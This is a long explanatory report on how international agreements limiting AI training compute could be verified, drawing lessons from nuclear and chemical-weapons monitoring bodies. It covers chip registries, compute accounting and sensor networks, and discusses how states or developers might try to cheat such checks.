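# Verifying AI computing power and AI models: what international monitoring bodies have learned and how it could apply

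## What verification is, who does it, and why computing power is a candidate

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. The term is used mostly in arms control, where states that distrust each other accept limits on nuclear material, chemical weapons or nuclear tests only if they can find out whether the others comply. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has asked whether the same practice could work for artificial intelligence, usually focusing on the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models. States would have a similar motive for verification, because one that restrains its own AI industry while a rival secretly continues may fall behind and gain little safety. But the practice is harder to apply to AI because a chip looks much the same whatever program it runs.

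Suppose several states agree that nobody will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Monitoring means collecting data over time, for example with a meter that records a data centre's electricity use every hour. The readings contribute to verification when someone uses them to judge whether the data centre's activity is consistent with the limit. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. A model could do alarmingly well on that test and still comply, since the agreement limits only the number of operations used in training. An audit checks one organisation's records and procedures against a standard, and the auditor is often a firm that the organisation itself has hired. A verifier can use audits, but an auditor who sees only the records a company provides will not find a data centre that the company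 left out of them.

Enforcement, such as sanctions, export bans or retaliation in kind, comes after the judgement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates enforcement from verification for the same reason that nuclear practice does, where the inspecting agency reports apparent violations and states decide what to do about them. The paper adds that other states can treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or define the refusal itself as a breach, without having to catch that state in the act. Even perfect verification of the cap would not show whether 10²⁶ was a sensible number.

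### The bodies that do this work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna since 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, called safeguards. The agency employs roughly 2,500 people, a few hundred of them inspectors, and has safeguards agreements with more than 180 states. It bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

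The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. It has 193 member states and a staff of about 500. Its inspectors watched the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023 when the United States, the last declared possessor, finished destroying its own. They also visit civilian chemical plants whose products or equipment could be used in a weapons programme.

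The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which signatory states set up in 1996, monitors the world for nuclear tests. It remains "preparatory" because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Its staff of around 300 already runs a worldwide sensor network, planned at 337 stations and laboratories, that detects the seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces of an explosion. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

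Scientific panels assess research rather than verify what states do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, assesses published climate research and summarises what scientists know and how certain they are. It does not send out inspectors or judge whether any state has kept a promise. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is similar in this respect.

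Bodies with inspectors are rarer than their fame suggests. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provides: independent verification, self-reporting that nobody checks, consultation only, or nothing. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s none and the 2010s two. The paper defines independent verification broadly. It cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as an achievement of that category, though Washington and Moscow relied on their own satellites rather than inspectors.

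They give two somewhat inconsistent explanations. The first is that verification needs mutual trust at a moment of high vulnerability. The second is that the most durable regimes arose between adversaries who stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to learn of it. The second fits the Cold War better and is closer to the view of Baker and colleagues, who cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as the kind of scare that can push rivals to cooperate quickly and deeply.

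### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. Analysts measure its work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision common in training. Analysts often express other chips as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. People in the field use "compute" to mean computing power used for AI, whether they count it in chips or in operations.

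A cluster is a group of chips that are linked by fast connections and work together on one job, or workload. A data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies power and cooling. Training workloads set a model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference workloads run the finished model to produce answers.

A rough calculation shows how these quantities hang together. Take 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed, a plausible figure for a large run:

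10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One can also estimate the computation from the model. A common rule of thumb for simple language models counts six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens then needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount. If a developer declared that model and that cluster, the two figures would be consistent. If the cluster had run for 300 days, about 200 days of work would be unexplained. To exceed the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would need about 32,000 of these chips for the 90 days, or the original 10,000 for more than nine months.

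### Why compute

A rule on AI could apply to compute, data, algorithms or electricity. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for compute because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space. Four properties of compute support this preference: large collections of AI chips are detectable, the chips can be counted, their owners and makers can deny others access to them, and few suppliers make them. All four still hold to some degree in late 2026, though most are weaker in practice than in theory.

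Training frontier models, the most capable of the day, is detectable because it costs billions of dollars and fills sites that are hard to overlook. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building powerful AI under present conditions, warns in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that monitoring large data centres would push violators to spread a training run over many smaller ones. As such distributed training improves, the size of a building becomes a less useful sign of frontier training.

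Countability poses fewer problems, because chips are discrete objects that leave a factory in known numbers, and their performance is public. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing power can produce a more capable model. If a better method cuts the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of ten, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP when states signed the agreement takes 10²⁵ a few years later and falls below the cap. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime could hold back a fixed capability, or a fixed amount of compute, for ever. Verification could oversee the frontier, so that people understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used, since most chips that run models can also train them. If a state bans large training runs, some data centre owners will say they only run models, and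 the state will need a way to check.

Chips are excludable, unlike code, which anyone can copy. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and its maker can refuse to sell it. US export controls rely on this. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. But Chinese entities have been able to use chips without owning them by renting computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that same week.

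Most proposals rely on the small number of chip suppliers. A few firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres partly because such a narrow supply chain is easier to secure. China is trying to add its own suppliers. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because the country was building its own range of chips, and he thought it "probably many years behind", though he is an official with export controls to defend. Whatever the true gap, a verifier could count advanced chips made in Chinese factories at the source only with Beijing's consent.

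Monitoring compute could also miss some risks. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to keep inspectors away from small clusters and consumer hardware. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

### Correct and complete declarations

Nearly all verification starts from a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds and does. The verifier must then establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. A developer might report a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that actually took 2 × 10²⁶, which would make the declaration incorrect. Or it might report that run truthfully but omit another one in a different building, which would make the declaration incomplete. The evidence that exposes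 the false figure often won't reveal the omitted run, because that evidence comes from the site the developer chose to declare.

Baker and colleagues took a framework of the IAEA's as their starting point and arrived at four subgoals for AI. They label them 1.A to 2.B:

- 1.A: the declared uses of compute took place as described, whether they were training, inference or work unrelated to AI.
- 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule demands.
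- 2.A: the declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared.
- 2.B: there are no undeclared large clusters, either inside known data centres or somewhere else.

Subgoal 1.A concerns correctness, while 2.A and 2.B concern completeness. Subgoal 1.B is needed because an honest declaration can describe a violation. A developer might report a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and hope that nobody does the calculation, or report training data that includes prohibited biological sequences. If all four statements are true, no large-scale use of compute broke the rule.

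The scheme also shows where any proposal is weakest, because a rational cheat picks the subgoal with the lowest detection probability, which is how often a check catches a real violation. (The false-alarm rate is how often a check raises an alarm when there is no violation.) If a verifier would catch a falsified training record nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten, the regime as a whole catches about three cheats in ten, and more work on training records will not raise that figure. A developer could also split a run, doing 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP unreported on a declared cluster and another 0.6 × 10²⁶ on a hidden one, and so stay below the cap in each place while exceeding it in total. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example a threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

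The paper then proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, analog sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle serve all four subgoals. According to the paper, states could start the three layers that depend on people fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, and determined states could probably circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. The paper is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review.

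### Where things stand in late 2026

No international agreement on verifying AI is in force, and at the start of December 2026 the states that matter most are not negotiating one. The closest thing to one in the United States is the White House accord of 29 September, in which the heads of six technology companies joined President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes provisions on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report by Mediafax that draws on AFP, calls the accord a voluntary code of conduct. It binds no state, and its auditors' work would be closer to company auditing than to treaty inspection.

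In September the United States and China announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one speaks of "Super Intelligence". Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so a verifier would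 have no text to check conduct against.

Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that Trump's executive order of 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" covers. A verifiable rule needs some level of capability above which closer checks begin, and the term cannot mark that level if it applies to every system. Trump has in any case ruled out international regulation for now. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

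Other governments are moving the opposite way, with less leverage. Thirty-two states and the European Commission back a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, an aggregator's account of a UN briefing. At the Barbados summit, in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The UN's envoy for digital technologies had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

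Nuclear verification has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. So for most of the treaty's last years, both sides relied largely on their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means.

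Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked out a successor, and no negotiations have followed. The declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi issued in Shenzhen on 19 November promises only a dialogue on nuclear risks. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, is somewhat more favorable to the declaration and notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures. China has barely any such arrangements with the United States, so AI negotiators would have little shared practice to build on.

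The most concrete limits of the autumn came from companies. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, into January, and that for 14 days after training a frontier model it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI argued the same day for limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic made both of its commitments unilaterally, and each amounts to a claim that certain chips will not be used for certain work for a certain time. To confirm such a claim, an outsider would have to know which chips the company controls and what all of them were used for during that time.

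## Declarations and accounting for material and chips

Inspectors need a list of a country's chips before they can judge what those chips did, and nuclear inspectors also start with a list of material. Under *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model text for safeguards, a state accepts checks on all the source and fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA then uses accountancy to check whether the quantities the state listed are right. Nobody runs such a system for AI chips, although several of its parts exist.

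### The material balance

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes the procedure for states. A state divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas, where the operator can measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays. Most sites form a single area, but a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, may need several. The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It then reports every increase and decrease, such as a delivery, a shipment or plutonium produced in a reactor, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. The initial stock plus the increases minus the decreases is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

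From time to time the operator measures what actually is there, and inspectors verify the result. The operator can then close the balance:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and finds 517 kg at the end, the recorded amount is 520 kg and the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the operator found more material than the recorded amount.

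When material comes in countable items, such as reactor fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and investigates any other value. Plants that handle powders and solutions almost never have a MUF of exactly zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. The inspector therefore compares the MUF with its uncertainty, σMUF, which combines the errors of all the measurements used to calculate it. A MUF is an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert, and the Handbook warns that it does not in itself indicate diversion.

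The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists how large the errors in a well-run plant's material balance should be. As standard deviations relative to the amount of material in the balance, they are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. The values are based on operating experience in the 1970s.

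### How much matters, and how soon

Whether a 1% error is small depends on how much plutonium a bomb-maker needs. The IAEA's measure of the amount needed is the significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

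Inspectors also need to detect a theft before the material can be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon, on the cautious assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. The shorter this conversion time, the more often inspectors need to check. The inspection goal for a plant therefore has a quantity component, which covers the loss of one significant quantity over a balance period, and a timeliness component, which covers its removal in a single action.

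At a hypothetical plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% makes σMUF 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the errors are normally distributed, an inspector who raises an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 132 kg will have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take 132 kg, enough for sixteen bombs by the IAEA's measure, for the chance of detection to reach 50%, and 263 kg for it to reach 95%.

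Balancing the accounts more often makes sudden thefts easier to detect. If the same 1% held for monthly balances, which is a generous assumption, each month's uncertainty would be 6.7 kg, and an inspector using the same 5% rule would catch the removal of 8 kg in one month about one time in three. But twelve such tests a year would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years, and diversion spread thinly over the year would remain hard to detect. Better scales can't fully solve this at a large plant. The IAEA treats accountancy as its fundamental measure but also uses seals and cameras.

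### A registry from factory to data centre

Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium because they are discrete items that can each carry a serial number, whereas small amounts of plutonium can be left behind in pipes. The counterpart of the nuclear accounts would be a registry that records where each chip is and who owns it, with the factory, the server builder, the distributor and the data centre as the balance areas. The IAEA already matches the shipments that one area reports with the receipts that another reports. A chip registry could allow the same check for each serial number, and any mismatch would be due to an error or a diversion rather than measurement uncertainty.

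In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They think the supply chain is narrow enough for this. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that such chips need, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If tracking failed, states could still halt production at the few plants involved. The paper considers only technical feasibility and does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may well be the harder part.

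The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls on chips, holds some of the records because exporters report quantities and end users to it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note that these records show cumulative past shipments, not what a site holds today. BIS therefore knows much about additions to inventory (X in the material balance) but almost nothing about the ending physical inventory (PE). It does require one class of approved foreign data centre to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to others.

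The opening balance would be the hardest entry in the registry, since millions of chips are already in use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the AI industry, has tried to work out who owns them from available information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips without a known owner. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of them.

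A million unaccounted-for chips is far more than the zero that the IAEA expects for countable items. If each chip matched an H100 and all of them ran together for 90 days at 40% of rated speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, thirty times the 10²⁶ FLOP cap in the earlier example. The chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten use one million only as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

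A material balance cannot reveal chips omitted from the initial report, because it only tracks chips that have been recorded. The IAEA faced versions of this problem in Iraq in 1991 and with North Korea's first inventory. If every new chip were registered from now on, the number of unrecorded chips would stop growing, and verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but today's frontier chips will be slow compared with their successors within a few years, so the chips missing from the initial report will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

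The registry would also need to record chips that have failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a world stock of 20.2 million would lose some 90,000 chips a year. Unless somebody confirms that the discarded chips no longer work, an owner could remove working chips from the registry by reporting them as failed, just as a nuclear operator can remove material from its accounts by overstating its waste.

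### Checking where the chips are

A registry entry is a declaration, so someone has to check it. Besides visits and video inspections, Avellar and Grunewald consider three ways to check a chip's location that BIS could introduce within about a year.

The cheapest method is to follow a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. The paper rates its effectiveness as low. Owners can forge documents, and a few large distributors supply a worldwide network of small resellers whose records the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot easily obtain.

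They rate random return requests more highly. BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip already sent to a prohibited country would probably not get back in time. For a given number of requests, the chance of catching a violation depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 2% are missing, 100 requests have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and 150 requests have a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance with 150 requests is about one in seven. The staff who receive the chips would have to recognise fake or relabelled ones. States that signed a treaty would presumably want the chips sent to a neutral office, since few governments would send their best processors to a rival's embassy.

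The third method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because networks are often slow. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with what chipmakers earn. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

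The method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping and storage. Capable adversaries can also distort the timing or take over a landmark server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the secret key the main weakness, since anyone who extracts it can give a false location. They expect chips to need better protection against tampering before states can rely on them. The method may already be good enough against smugglers, because it raises their costs, but a state with its own engineers and physical access to the chip is harder to guard against.

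American law may soon require location checks on advanced chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would oblige the Commerce Department to demand them. The bill would produce no information about chips that stay in the United States, which China would want in any agreement that bound both countries. China would also probably not accept checks that rely on landmark servers run by Nvidia.

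### Accounting for operations

Even a perfect registry shows only where the chips are. What they did is a matter for compute accounting, which estimates the operations a cluster could have performed and compares the total with what its owner declared:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. With the chip speed, 40% utilisation and 90 days of the earlier example, but 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, this gives:

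100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Now suppose that the accounts of this cluster have an error of 2%. Over the 90 days, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the unexplained 2% would reach that threshold in about 145 days. As at the plutonium plant, a small percentage of a large flow exceeds the amount that matters. For a whole country with five million such chips, 2% is 100,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days if someone could run them as a single cluster.

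An error of 2% is also optimistic. A verifier can count chips and hours almost exactly. A chip's peak speed is public, but it depends on the numerical precision of the calculations, so an agreement would have to specify which precision to use. Utilisation is the least certain term. If a verifier knows only that it was between 35% and 45%, the total is uncertain by an eighth in each direction, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example, nearly four times the EU threshold. Power meters could narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to calculate the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster and how much power it would then draw.

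Scher and Thiergart instead count the chip-hours that remain unverified. A data centre logs what its chips did, a verifier confirms as much of the log as possible, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The cluster above has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the verifier would have to confirm nearly 97% of the log. Over a year, with 876 million chip-hours to account for, the figure rises to more than 99%. A cautious verifier would require an even higher share, because a hidden run might use the chips more efficiently than a declared one. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the argument is far from easy to make with most methods of distinguishing workloads.

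All of this becomes easier with a higher threshold. The table uses the same chips and the same 40% utilisation throughout.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Time in which an unexplained 2% of a 100,000-chip cluster reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 14 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 145 days |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 4 years |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 40 years |

An accounting error of 2% at one site hardly matters when the verifier is looking for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the verifier needs evidence other than totals to detect runs that small.

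### Where chips differ from plutonium

If someone diverts plutonium, the next physical inventory will come up short by that amount. Computing doesn't use up chips, so an owner can run a forbidden job on them in March and present every one to inspectors in April, with zero material unaccounted for (MUF). Counting chips is therefore closer to counting reactors than to weighing plutonium, since it establishes capacity.

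Accounting for the plutonium made in a reactor is a closer parallel to compute accounting. The operator has to record how much heat the reactor has produced, because the amount of new plutonium follows from that. An inspector who knows the reactor and its output can calculate what should be in the spent fuel, much as one who knows a cluster and its hours can calculate how many operations it performed. The inspector can also return to the spent fuel years later, but computing operations leave no material to measure. A training run does produce a file of parameters, but the owner can copy, move or hide it on ordinary equipment, and it doesn't reliably show how much computing went into it. Compute accounting has no equivalent of PE, the physical ending inventory in the nuclear equation, so a gap in the log is usually permanent unless someone kept enough data to run the job again.

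The amount of plutonium needed for a weapon stays the same, while the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart list this as one of the core difficulties of verification. Developers don't have to publish their methods, so a verifier might not know how far the compute requirement has fallen.

### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA's concept of a significant quantity can still be adapted to compute. It would be the approximate number of operations for which the possibility of training a model with a specified dangerous ability cannot be excluded. The ability has to be chosen before the number can be set. Everyone agrees that the dangerous product of plutonium is a nuclear weapon, but the candidates for AI range from help with pathogens to the automation of AI research, and each would have its own number.

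Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft regimes that would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in one draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, a thousandfold range. Some of this variation reflects different views of the danger rather than of the technology. The strictest draft also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The IAEA likewise sets different quantities for different nuclear materials, depending on how much more processing they would need for use in a weapon. An agreement on AI would need the same distinction because anyone can download capable models and build on them.

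The timeliness goal also has a counterpart in the time a cluster needs to perform one significant quantity of operations. If the owner of the 100,000 chips used all of them for a forbidden run, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in 29. Nuclear reporting deadlines would be too slow to catch this, since the IAEA may not learn of an inventory change made on the first day of a month until two months later. Accounts for large clusters would have to be updated nearly continuously.

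The computing power needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP on the day states sign an agreement, and the requirement halves every year. After three years it needs 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 4,000 of the chips in the table can do in 90 days what previously took 32,000. If the requirement halves every eight months, 1,400 chips are enough after three years. If it takes two years to halve, the number is about 11,000. These rates are illustrative. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assume that the requirement will fall and say the urgency of better detection depends on how fast, but they don't estimate the rate. They add that faster chips and distributed training make even an unchanged threshold harder to police.

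Lowering the threshold to keep up makes compute harder to account for. Each tenfold cut brings in clusters a tenth the size, which have many more owners, and reduces the tolerable accounting error to a tenth of what it was. One of the drafts would already monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. At some point the threshold becomes too low for counting compute to be useful, and the agreement has to rely on tests of the models themselves or on other evidence.

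The IAEA's significant quantities appear in its inspection criteria, not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency could revise them without amending the treaty. The EU AI Act similarly requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An international agreement could set its threshold in a technical annex with a yearly review. But each revision would restrict some countries' developers more than others', and governments would suspect the motives behind it, so the parties would do well to agree at the outset on what evidence can trigger a revision.

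## Continuous monitoring by sensors

Chips keep no record of the work they have done, so a verifier who visits a data centre twice a year learns little about the months in between. Sensors that record continuously could cover those months. The CTBTO holds about 30 years of data from sensors that monitor for nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth. Research on sensors for AI chips is much newer. The experiments described below all date from 2026, and the largest covers 117 hours of chip time.

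### The International Monitoring System

A group of government scientists designed the test-ban network before diplomats had finished the treaty. The network's 337 planned facilities consist of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO, in *The International Monitoring System*, describes four technologies:

| Technology | Planned stations | What the instruments measure | Where the explosion would be |
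|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean | Underwater |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | In the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases | In the atmosphere, or underground or underwater if material escapes |

Eleven stations can cover the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through deep water with little loss. The laboratories help identify the radioactive substances that the radionuclide stations collect. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the CTBTO had fully certified 293 of the 321 stations by the end of 2025, and work on 13 had not begun.

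Local institutions operate the stations under contract, so when a state is under suspicion, its own people may be running some of the instruments. Each station adds a digital signature to its data so that the International Data Centre in Vienna can check that the data are authentic. The equipment housings also carry devices that reveal tampering. An AI verifier would need both protections, since its sensors would sit inside the data centres of the companies and states it was checking.

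### From a tremor to a suspected test

An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compression waves, called P waves, and slower S waves, which shake the ground sideways. In the Earth's crust they travel at roughly 6 and 3.5 kilometres per second, so the gap between their arrivals grows by about one second every 8.4 km. A station that records a gap of 60 seconds is about 500 km from the source. Distances from three stations are enough to locate the source on a map. In practice, software searches for the location, depth and time that best fit the arrival times at many stations, and some stations have arrays of instruments that also show which direction a wave came from.

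The software automatically compiles three lists of events, completing the last within six hours of the first recording, according to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. Analysts then correct that last list to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events in the bulletin from 2000 to 2024, or about 89 a day.

Nearly all of the seismic events that the sensors detect are earthquakes. Analysts can rule out many as explosions by their depth, because nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres down. For the rest, the shape of the signal helps. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more S waves and more of the long, slow waves that travel along the surface. An explosion therefore tends to have weak surface waves for the size of its P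 waves.

The data centre applies tests of this sort automatically. From 25 years of results, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect the tests to exclude 32% of reviewed events as natural or non-nuclear. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, which is too small to test, and 19% have too little data. The tests cannot exclude the remaining 14%. If that share held throughout, the tests would have left about 114,000 events between 2000 and 2024 as possible explosions, in a period with six known nuclear tests.

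Analysts also cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size by its seismic waves. To confirm that an explosion was nuclear, the network must detect radioactive particles or gases, especially xenon, which doesn't react with rock and so can seep out of a test chamber. Wind then has to carry the gas to a station, and a well-sealed test may release too little to measure. Member states therefore receive the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected explosion within hours, and any radionuclide evidence later (CTBTO, 2026).

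### The threshold and the record

Executive Secretary Robert Floyd said in a CTBTO (2026) statement of 6 February that the system can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

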